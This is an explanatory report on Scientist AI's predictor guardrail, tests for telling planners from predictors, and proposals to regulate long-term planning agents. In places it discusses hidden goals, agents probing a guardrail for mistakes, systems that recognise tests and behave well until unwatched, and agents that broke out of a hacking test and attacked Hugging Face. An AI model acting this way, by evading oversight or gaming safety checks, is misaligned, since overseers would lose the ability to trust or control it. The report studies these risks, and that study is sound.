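The guardrail is a check the scaffold runs before it releases an answer. The scaffold uses the predictor to estimate the probability p of a specified harm if it releases the answer and if it stays silent, then calculates how much releasing the answer raises the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). If the probability is 1 in 10,000 with silence and 3 in 10,000 with the answer, the increase is about 1.1. The scaffold withholds the answer if the increase is above a set threshold.

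The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm. Bengio and colleagues therefore call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would still raise the log-odds of the harm under the posterior by more than an acceptable amount. Such a predictor underestimates harm in cases the guardrail needs to block.

The theorem limits the chance that training produces one. It sorts all possible predictors into narrow bands, so that those in a band have nearly the same loss J. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's numbers are random. C is the largest factor by which training can raise that share within a band. At every step of training,

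probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The theorem holds because, in each band, the share of dangerous predictors is at most C times its initial value. That makes it at most C × R, so the average over the bands is too. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. If C were a billion, the limit would be 1, which no probability can exceed anyway.

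Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate R or C for a real system, so the case depends on their reasons for thinking both are small.

The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. The paper's example is a predictor used as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 healthy users over 100 critical turns of conversation each, the predictor would have to wrongly pass 10,000 messages. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

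C should be small because training gives no direct signal towards harm. Bengio uses Go to explain why a signal is needed. If about one move in 100 is good enough and a game takes about 100 such moves, random play wins with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰⁰. Programs still learn to win because their training rewards winning. Scientist AI's training would not reward harm, so it could find a dangerous predictor only by accident.

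### Are dangerous predictors really that rare?

The figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ depends on the errors being independent, and they could easily have one cause. A network that had learned to treat warm, supportive messages as safe might misjudge all 10,000, and the chance of that is the chance of learning one bad habit. The habit would be right in most ordinary conversations, much as the Leela chess network's caution is usually right. Bengio and colleagues say that their figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. They add that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the harmful errors coincide with errors that networks commonly make.

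Their design offers some protection against such habits. A minimum share of the training questions must concern safety, so a systematic mistake about harm raises the loss, and training tends to reduce it. The strength of this effect depends on whether those questions cover the cases in which the habit fails.

Rarity before training is also weak evidence by itself, because accurate predictors are extremely rare among random networks too, yet training finds them. Grouping predictors into bands by loss addresses this problem, since dangerous predictors are then compared only with others of the same loss. But the claim that dangerous predictors are rare within each band is hard to test, because random networks almost never fall into the low-loss bands where a useful predictor would end up. Bengio and colleagues suggest using sampling methods from statistical physics to search for them in each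 band. This search could refute the claim by finding many dangerous predictors, but it could not prove the claim.

A network might also develop an internal search because searching helps it predict, and the search might come to pursue a goal other than prediction. Scientist AI includes a component that writes explanations in ordinary language, and the predictor assigns a probability to each statement in them. Bengio and colleagues argue that a hidden goal should therefore either appear in the explanations or require coordinated errors that make the probabilities inconsistent, which raises the loss. They concede that a network might hold beliefs that it never puts into words. Getting a model to report everything it has learned, a problem called eliciting latent knowledge, remains unsolved.

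Cohen et al.'s twin hypotheses, which match trusted people until something unprecedented happens and then pursue a goal, are less of a threat to a predictor that averages over hypotheses by their posterior weight. A twin with a millionth of the weight shifts the average by about a millionth. The twin was dangerous in their proof because a planner sought it out. Averaging involves no such search, so the protection lasts as long as nothing searches for the predictor's mistakes.

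A simpler result doesn't depend on the claim about C. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the posterior, and the system becomes as safe as one whose guardrail used the posterior directly. This still assumes that the posterior assigns a high probability to the harm and that small risks don't accumulate. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01, and the increases added up, the odds of harm would rise about 22,000-fold, even though every answer might have passed the guardrail.

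The theorem addresses only the danger that the predictor itself behaves as if it had a hidden goal. It doesn't cover people who misuse an honest predictor, mistakes caused by missing data, queries designed to trick the system, or interactions between several predictors. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists some of these limits, but also claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That is true of the posterior, which is both the most accurate target and the honest one, but less clearly true of a product that withholds risky answers and can't learn from its customers' reactions.

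### What exists so far

The 2026 paper is theoretical. It specifies what the program that marks facts and claims must do but doesn't include a finished version, and it leaves experiments to future work. Fornasiere and colleagues say Scientist AI is being built, with tests of each component at increasing scales.

Some of the mathematics has worked on a small scale. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues cited experiments in which neural networks learned to propose causal theories roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. The theories were short and covered specialised subjects, the networks were far smaller than leading language models, and nobody had yet shown that the methods would scale.

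LawZero's 2025 plan was to adapt an existing language model into a guardrail in the short term and to train a predictor from scratch in the long term. The formal safety argument applies to the predictor trained from scratch. It relies on counting dangerous predictors among randomly initialised networks, and the 2026 paper specifies that the predictor should not start from a pretrained language model, which has already learned to imitate people. LawZero therefore has a weaker safety case for the guardrail, which it could finish sooner.

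### Building an agent on top of a predictor

A user can easily turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what someone pursuing a goal would do next, having a program take that action, and reporting the result back. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues listed this among the ways people could misuse Scientist AI, deliberately or by accident. The whole system would pursue the user's goal, even though the predictor would still have no goal of its own.

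Fornasiere and colleagues would let the public ask the predictor only factual questions, and none about how an agent would behave, such as how an expert chemist would make an illegal drug. This rule would be hard to apply. Whether a policy will cut carbon emissions, one of their own examples of a useful question, depends largely on how people and companies behave. They also propose having a second copy of the predictor screen questions and answers for harm. This guardrail is separate software, so someone who obtained a copy of the predictor could run it without the guardrail. Fornasiere and colleagues say that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties.

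Bengio also wants to build agents on purpose. In his plan, a separate agent that nobody fully trusts proposes an action, the predictor estimates the chance that the action will cause harm, and the system blocks the action if that chance is too high. People would decide what counts as harm, preferably by democratic means. In his 2025 talk, Bengio called the predictor only one piece of a safe agent, which would also need a design that kept it from exploiting weaknesses in this guardrail. He said he had plans for such a design but did not describe them.

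The theorem doesn't extend to such agents, as Bengio and colleagues state. One reason is that an agent may search for the predictor's mistakes, and the theorem doesn't limit honest mistakes. Suppose the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in 10,000. An agent that proposes a single harmful plan will almost certainly fail, but one that proposes 10,000 different harmful plans has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through, even if it picks them at random. Such persistence is realistic, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face rarely gave up on impossible tasks.

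Doing nothing is also a less reliable fallback for an agent than for a predictor. The designers assume that having the guardrail withhold a forecast is the cautious choice. But a self-driving car at motorway speed cannot safely do nothing, and an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records could do damage. Bengio and colleagues say each such system needs its own safe default action.

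The design fits better with a milder kind of agency, in which the scaffold may search a database or run a simulation if this improves the answer to the current question. If a learned component chooses the searches, engineers should score it on how much it improves the prediction, not on its effects in the world. But training the predictor itself on feedback from its own actions would bring back the pressure that the design removes.

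### Tools, agents and competition

The argument over whether useful AI has to act is older than today's language models. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which finds the best route and shows it to the driver, who decides whether to follow it. He expected that advanced AI could work the same way.

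Google Maps compares routes and picks the best one, so it is a planner, though it can take few actions. Karnofsky's division therefore depends on who carries out the plan, while Bengio's depends mainly on whether the system prefers some outcomes to others. A planner used as a tool could still shape its advice to get a particular result if its score depended on what people did with that advice.

Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would win commercially, because waiting for a person to approve each step is slow and expensive. He also argued that agents would become more intelligent, because a system that can choose its own data, calculations and experiments learns more than one that can't.

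Bengio and colleagues accepted much of the commercial argument in 2025. They wrote that competition between companies and between countries selects for more autonomous systems, and cited an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about 10 quadrillion dollars. They think only global coordination can stop such a race, and they hope countries would agree on limits more easily if a safer kind of AI could supply many of the same benefits.

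The 2026 paper answers Gwern's point about intelligence by suggesting that the scaffold can gather information and people can run experiments while the predictor stays neutral. This recovers some of what an agent would learn, but people are still slow, which was the other half of Gwern's argument.

Events up to 2026 support Gwern's commercial argument. Companies have moved beyond systems that only answer questions to ones that act. OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents in a single hacking test, and an ordinary customer had an agent to handle his gym bookings. Even the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack used AI agents for much of their reading. Gwern's other argument also has some support, because developers now improve their models by letting them run commands and training them on the results.

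LawZero has not finished a system like Scientist AI, so the spread of agents doesn't show that such a system would lose to them. It would be at a disadvantage, though, because a developer would have to pay to train it from scratch. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues said that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so the developer would also have to keep up with the leading companies.

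A predictor used as a guardrail doesn't compete with agents for the same work. A company whose agents might break into another firm's servers has a commercial reason to want an independent estimate of what those agents are about to do, as long as the check costs less than the damage it prevents. Companies may therefore still use predictors to supervise agents, even if competition leaves little room for predictors to replace them.

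## How can an assessor tell the two apart, and what should follow?

An assessor usually sees a finished product, and both kinds of system can produce the same output. The shop's planner chose to alter the ledger, and a predictor trained on that planner's records would alter it too. Researchers have devised formal tests that look for stronger evidence than a single output. Some require experiments on the system and others only a record of its behaviour, but all can give misleading results.

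### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts something as an agent if it would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit meets this definition, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

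Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. Suppose the experimenters then put the cheese on the left 90% of the time and let the mouse learn this over many trials. If it starts going left, its choice depends on what the choice achieves, so it passes the test.

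A further experiment identifies the mouse's goal. The mouse would also change direction if the ice became so slippery that it usually slid the wrong way. But if its position stopped affecting whether it got the cheese, it would no longer respond to changes in the ice. The mouse's position is therefore only a means to its goal of getting the cheese.

The shop could run the same test. Suppose supplier B's van breaks down, and B now delivers on only 50% of mornings. A planner that scores the boxes on the shelf switches to A as soon as its world model includes the change. The system that predicts the manager's habits keeps giving its old answer until someone trains it on new records.

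The answer can depend on where the assessor draws the system's boundary. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, so the thermostat alone fails the test. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its designers together pass. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues count the process of reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, which no longer changes after training.

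MuZero would fail this test even though it compares possible moves by their results and is therefore a planner. If someone changed the rules of Go after its training, its learned model would still predict the old game, and it would not adapt. Language models are easier to test because an assessor can use the instructions to describe a change, without altering the model's weights. For example, an assessor could tell one copy of a coding agent that the grader checks only the final program, tell another that the grader also reads every command, and compare what they do.

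The test can also reveal a planner where a designer expected none. Earlier researchers had proposed a recommendation system that aims for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, so that it gains nothing by changing the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues show that this safeguard depends on how engineers built the model. If they fitted it to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would alter the predictions and therefore the recommendations, so the system would be adapting to its own influence on people.

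To run the full procedure, an assessor must list the relevant variables, be able to change how each one works, and make the system aware of each change. Even then, the result is guaranteed to be correct only if agents always respond in the best possible way. When a person and a robot share one goal, the procedure wrongly identifies them as a single agent. If the assessor leaves the real goal off the list, the procedure labels a variable that leads to it as the goal instead.

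### Comparing two explanations

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, need no experiments, only a record of what the system observed and did. They compare two kinds of explanation. A "device" follows rules that connect inputs to outputs, such as "turn when there is a wall in front", while an "agent" acts to achieve a goal, with occasional mistakes. If both explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

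P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

where G is the probability that the agent explanations, averaged together, give to the observed actions, and D is the same for the device explanations.

The researchers tested this on a triangle that moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle was an agent, its goal could be any one of the balloons. If it was a device, it chose its direction from its last move and the contents of the square in front of it, which allows about 10¹⁴ different sets of rules. The researchers chose the paths themselves. The table shows how surprising each path was under each explanation, as the negative logarithm of its probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

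| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Along the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 were enough | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| At random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The circling path was nearly 300 million times as probable under the device explanations as under the agent ones, while the direct path was about 900 times as probable under the agent explanations. The slow path still looked like an agent's because the balloon was hard to reach by following simple rules.

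On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device explanations gave this path a surprise of 64.5, and explanations using an agent with one fixed goal fit worse, at 92.1. When the researchers allowed agents to change goals, the surprise fell to 30.3. The behaviour was the same, but the verdict changed from device to agent because the researchers had considered another kind of agent.

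Orseau and colleagues accept that whether a system counts as an agent depends on the observer's knowledge and assumptions. A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "switch on below 20°C" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near 20°C". AlphaGo's policy network plays Go well without searching. Listing its weights would take far longer than saying "it wants to win at Go", so the agent explanation is more natural. By this report's definition, the network alone is not a planner, since nobody has shown that it compares moves by their results.

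Kenton and colleagues point out two other weaknesses. If a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, neither explanation can be much shorter than the choice itself. The method also relies only on what a system actually did, so it may classify something that is useful by accident, such as the rock in the pipe, as an agent.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a system a numerical score instead of classifying it as an agent or a device. The score measures how much better an observer can predict the system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it acts at random.

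For each goal, they consider a range of goal-seekers, from careless to perfect. In a single decision, a goal-seeker chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected score). If β is zero it chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more reliably. Goal-directedness is

average log-probability under the best-fitting β − average log-probability under random choice

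Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The assumed goal gives a score of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The calculation has four steps:

1. A goal-seeker moves towards the cheese with probability exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β)).
2. The best fit makes this probability 0.8. That requires exp(2β) = 4, so β = ln 2, or about 0.69.
3. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.
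4. Under random choice it is ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that chose at random would score 0. Doubling all the values in the goal doesn't change the mouse's score, because the best-fitting β halves.

The same calculation for the shop shows how much depends on the goal the assessor has in mind.

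| System | Goal: the ledger figure | Goal: boxes on the shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Always alters the ledger (C) | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Always orders from B | 0 | 1.10 |
| Predictor of the manager | 0.41 | 0.29 |

With three actions, the maximum score is ln 3, or about 1.10. A system that always orders from B gets the maximum if the assessor thinks to test for the shelf goal, but zero if the assessor tests only for the ledger goal, for which B is the middle option. A system that always alters the ledger gets the maximum for both goals, because reliably getting the worst result counts as much as evidence of a goal as reliably getting the best. MacDermott and colleagues say that researchers could add a minus sign to the scores of systems that do worse than chance.

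The predictor scores 0.41 for the ledger goal even though it doesn't compare anything. The manager favours A, which has the lowest expected ledger figure, so the assumption that the predictor wants a low figure predicts its output fairly well. A positive score therefore can't show that a system plans.

The measure helps separate planning from prediction. A system scores zero for any goal it can't affect, so an accurate forecast of next week's weather doesn't count as an attempt to change the weather. MacDermott and colleagues also proved that if a system can affect a later result only through an earlier one, it scores at least as high for the earlier result as for the later one. An assessor can therefore look for signs of a goal in tomorrow's events without waiting for next week's. But a high score for tomorrow's events doesn't show whether the system's horizon extends further.

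The measure was tested on an agent that tries to reach a corner of a 40-square grid without falling off a cliff. As the agent moved more randomly, its score fell towards zero. The score was also lower when the goal was easier, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. An optimal agent scored 37.8 when its target was a single square and 18.9 when the target covered four squares.

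MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their measure of goal-directedness. The assessor needs to be able to run different policies in the system's environment, and the calculation may be impractical for large systems. Any system that acts predictably gets the maximum score if the assumed goal can be the actions themselves, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would show little. Two policies that differ only in one early choice can also get very different scores if that choice takes them to different places.

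*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises this definition and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It raises similar problems for researchers who look for goals inside a network, since they too must decide what counts as a goal. The shop table supports part of this criticism. But an assessor often has a specific worry, such as whether a coding agent tries to obtain passwords, and can measure behaviour against that one goal without settling which goals the system really has.

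### Five questions about a system

These tests are hard to run on a large commercial system, but an assessor can use them to work out what to ask its developer. Many of the answers are in the training code and the product's design documents.

1. What did training or search optimise, and could the system's outputs affect that quantity?
2. How far ahead did results count?
3. What does its world model cover?
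4. What can it act on?
5. What software surrounds it, including any that chooses its goals, stores its notes or runs several copies?

The table applies the questions to typical versions of four systems.

| | Credit-scoring model | Chess engine | Chat model without tools | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | Error on past loans | Result of the game | Text prediction, then people's ratings | Text prediction, then ratings and passing tests |
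| Horizon | None | End of the game | End of the answer | End of the attempt, perhaps hundreds of commands |
| World model | How applicants' records relate to default | The board and the rules | Most things people write about | The same, with more about computers |
| Acts on | The score a lender sees | Pieces on a board | What the reader thinks and does | Files, programs and perhaps the internet |
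| Surrounding software | The lender's cut-off and retraining schedule | The game interface | The conversation window | Tools, permissions, stored notes, perhaps other agents |
| Kind | Predictor | Planner | Mixed | Mixed, and often a planner in use |

The credit-scoring model is a predictor as long as engineers fit it to fixed records and the bank doesn't choose between versions by how much they earn from real customers. It can still do serious harm, so an assessor should check for bias in those records, poor performance on unusual applicants, and forecasts that cause the defaults they predict.

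The chess engine is the clearest planner of the four. If someone changed its rule file so that the player who is checkmated wins, it would immediately search for ways to get checkmated. It also plays far better than any person. Yet it poses almost no risk, because its world model contains only the board and its only actions are moves.

Changing the chess engine one part at a time shows what would make it dangerous. A faster search would only help it win more games. An internet connection alone would make no difference, because the engine searches only over chess moves, which don't include sending messages. But if its developers also gave it a world model that included the opponent's computer, let it send commands, and scored it on its results over a whole season, the plans it compares would include breaking into that computer, which could benefit it for many games.

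A planning system would still need to be able to carry out its plan. If it gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from mistakes, a 100-step plan succeeds about 0.6% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the plan succeeds about 90% of the time. Planning therefore matters for the gravest risks in combination with scope, capability and horizon. A system that is weak in any of these is much less able to take control from people.

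The chat model has a very broad world model but can act only through its reader. Its rating scheme deserves the closest look, because if the company rewarded it when users came back the following week, its horizon would extend well past the answer, and training could favour answers that make people dependent on it.

The coding agent combines a broad world model with many possible actions and training that rewards results. The agents that broke into Hugging Face acted on a mistaken belief about their scorer, which suggests that such a system responds to the effects it expects. An assessor should examine the agent's permissions and grading program, and run the agent with the same software that customers will use. Developers can reduce the risk by giving each run only the files and network access it needs and by logging every command.

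### A ban on the most capable planners

Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell proposed a stricter response in *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*, published in *Science* in 2024. The article focuses on systems that plan over a long time horizon far more effectively than people do. Reinforcement learning agents are its main example, but its argument covers all "long-term planning agents". It proposes forbidding developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind and strictly controlling the resources needed to build them.

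The proposal thus applies only to systems that are of a certain type and reach a certain level of ability. It would not cover the chess engine, which can't plan about the world, or the credit-scoring model, which doesn't plan at all. Today's coding agents are of the relevant type if they plan over long enough periods, and whether the proposal covered them would then depend on where regulators set the level of ability.

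Regulators would normally test a system to find out how capable and safe it is, but Cohen and his co-authors argue that tests are unlikely to reveal the danger in a sufficiently capable agent. CHAI, the Berkeley research centre that announced the article, explains that testers want to know whether a system would try to escape human control if given the chance, but they don't want to give it that chance. A test that offers a real chance to escape may be catastrophic, while a capable system may recognise a fake one and behave well until it is free to act.

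Passing a test is weak evidence that a system is safe if a dangerous system could recognise the test. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a system would seize control if it could, and that a safe system always passes. If a dangerous system would pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the probability that the system is dangerous to about 1%. If a dangerous system would recognise the test and pass 99% of the time, a pass lowers that probability only to 9.9%.

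*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) lists other ways for an agent to pass. It might act harmlessly until a date after its release, or misbehave only when its supervisors aren't watching.

Tests are still useful despite this argument. OpenAI learned a great deal from the agents that broke out of its hacking test, and failing a test is good evidence of danger even when passing is poor evidence of safety. The argument fully applies only to systems that can reliably tell a test from real use and have a reason to hide what they would do. But a regulator can't wait for proof that a system meets both conditions, because such a system would conceal it.

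In a passage that Osogami quotes, Cohen and his co-authors therefore say that regulators should treat a system as dangerously capable if its developers used enough resources that it might have dangerous abilities. This puts the burden on the developer, who could not escape the rule by showing that the agent had behaved well in every test so far.

Osogami notes that the only specific measure of capability the article suggests is the computation used in training, and the article doesn't set an amount. Computation is easy to count, but it can't be used to tell a planning system from a prediction system. The predictor LawZero intends to build might need as many chips as a leading agent, so an inspector would also have to check what each training run optimises.

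### Limits on acting alone

Osogami, a researcher at IBM, agrees that advanced long-term planners could be catastrophic but doubts that regulators can identify them by training computation. A common estimate is that training a language model takes six operations per adjustable number for each token of text. By that estimate, Llama 3.1, with 405 billion adjustable numbers and 15 trillion training tokens, took 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion operations, or about 4 × 10²⁵. But a developer can make the same network much better at planning without adding to that total, by letting it reason for longer or search through more options when it runs.

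Counting the computation used at run time creates other problems. The effect of this computation on ability depends heavily on the task and the model. Many people can run copies of one agent at the same time, which makes it more likely that one copy finds a dangerous shortcut. An agent can save its results for later, which makes it hard to tell where one run ends. If it keeps learning from its own work, running and training become the same activity.

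Osogami would instead regulate how many actions an agent may take in a row without a person involved. He assumes that developers can recognise and block harmful single actions, and that a short series of actions isn't much riskier. Nobody can be confident that thousands or millions of actions are safe when a system has chosen them to work well together. In the simplest version of his rule, if experience shows that sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk, regulators may allow sequences of T, so the limit rises one action at a time.

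The number of actions matters even when each one is nearly safe. If every action had an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, 1,000 actions would carry a 0.1% risk and a million would carry a 63% risk. A planner's actions are not independent, since it may choose early ones to make later ones possible, so the true risk could be much higher.

This rule has a practical advantage over the *Science* proposal because a developer can count actions without knowing how the agent was built or what state the world is in. It also applies to a predictor that someone has turned into an agent with a short script. A required pause lets people review what the agent has done before it continues.

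But the length of a sequence is only a rough guide to danger. A thermostat may act millions of times, while the agent that cancelled a stranger's gym booking needed only a few steps. Osogami partly allows for the thermostat by treating a sequence as low-risk if it is similar enough to others with a good record. A developer could also put a thousand operations into one command. And 1,200 cooperating agents with a limit of 100 actions each could together take 120,000 actions, so the regulator would need to count actions across copies.

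Relying on past experience also brings back the testing problem. An agent waiting for a better opportunity will behave well in short runs, and people will then allow it longer ones because of its good record. The limit would slow such an agent down and give people more chances to catch it, but it would not prove that the next step was safe.

### What the law looks at now

The two most prominent laws on advanced models in force in late 2026, in the European Union and California, don't distinguish between systems that plan and systems that predict. The EU AI Act defines an AI system by its ability to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", so the same definition covers both.

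The Act classifies general-purpose models mainly by how much computation was used to train them. As Osogami explains, it presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer then has extra duties. The European Commission can also designate other models using the Act's criteria, which include a model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use, but autonomy doesn't trigger the duties by itself.

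Other parts of the Act regulate how systems are used. Since February 2025 it has banned certain practices, such as using profiling alone to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The *Science* proposal would leave this use of prediction untouched. The Act also classes credit scoring as high-risk, although The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 at the earliest.

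California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, the danger that worries Cohen, but a company's duties under the Act depend on training computation and revenue. President Biden's 2023 executive order also used a computation threshold, but President Trump revoked it.

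| Rule | What decides whether it applies |
|---|---|
| *Science* proposal (2024) | Long-term planning, and enough resources for dangerous ability |
| Osogami's proposal (2025) | Number of actions in a row without a person |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Mainly training computation |
| EU AI Act, banned and high-risk practices | Use |
| California's act | Training computation and revenue |

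A chat model and a coding agent can run on the same network. The computation thresholds treat that network the same way in both products, although the agent can delete files and the chat model can't. Osogami's rule would distinguish them by how they operate, and the *Science* proposal by whether they plan over long periods and how capable they are.

### Objections to a rule about planning

The boundary between planning and prediction systems is vague, and critics can object that this makes it unenforceable. The formal tests give conflicting results for AlphaGo's policy network and for trained policies in general, and "long-term" and "sufficiently capable" have no natural cut-off. Lawmakers could choose an arbitrary one, as they do with speed limits, but police can enforce speed limits because they can measure speed. Regulators have no equally good way to measure planning ability, so both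 the *Science* proposal and current laws use the amount of computation instead.

A regulator could avoid some of the vagueness by basing the rule on how a system was trained. The training code shows whether the developer rewarded the system for results, and over how many steps. An inspector can check this more easily than whether the finished network searches internally. But the rule would not cover a planner that emerged from training on prediction alone.

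A company might also describe its coding agent as a language model with a script attached, or sell a planner as an adviser whose plans a person approves with one click. It could divide a month's work into 30 one-day runs and have each run leave notes for the next. This could really shorten the planning horizon if training rewarded only what happened within each day, but if the notes carried one plan through the whole month, the whole system would still be planning for a month. The rule would therefore have to cover the network, its software and its stored notes together, whatever the company called the product.

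The objection that could cost companies the most money is that the ban would block useful systems. It would not affect the grid operator's scheduler, which has a narrow model and few actions, but if the capability threshold were low enough, it could stop developers from building better coding and research agents. Cohen told British lawmakers in 2023 that good imitations of people could supply much of the same value. That may be true of work people already do well, but developers add reward because they want systems that do better than the people they imitate. A country that gave this up would lose some discoveries and some business to countries that did not.

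The size of that loss depends on where regulators set the threshold. A high threshold would allow most present uses, but developers might cross it before anyone noticed, since tests are least reliable for the most capable planners. A low threshold would give more warning but would also forbid many agents that could never have taken control of anything.
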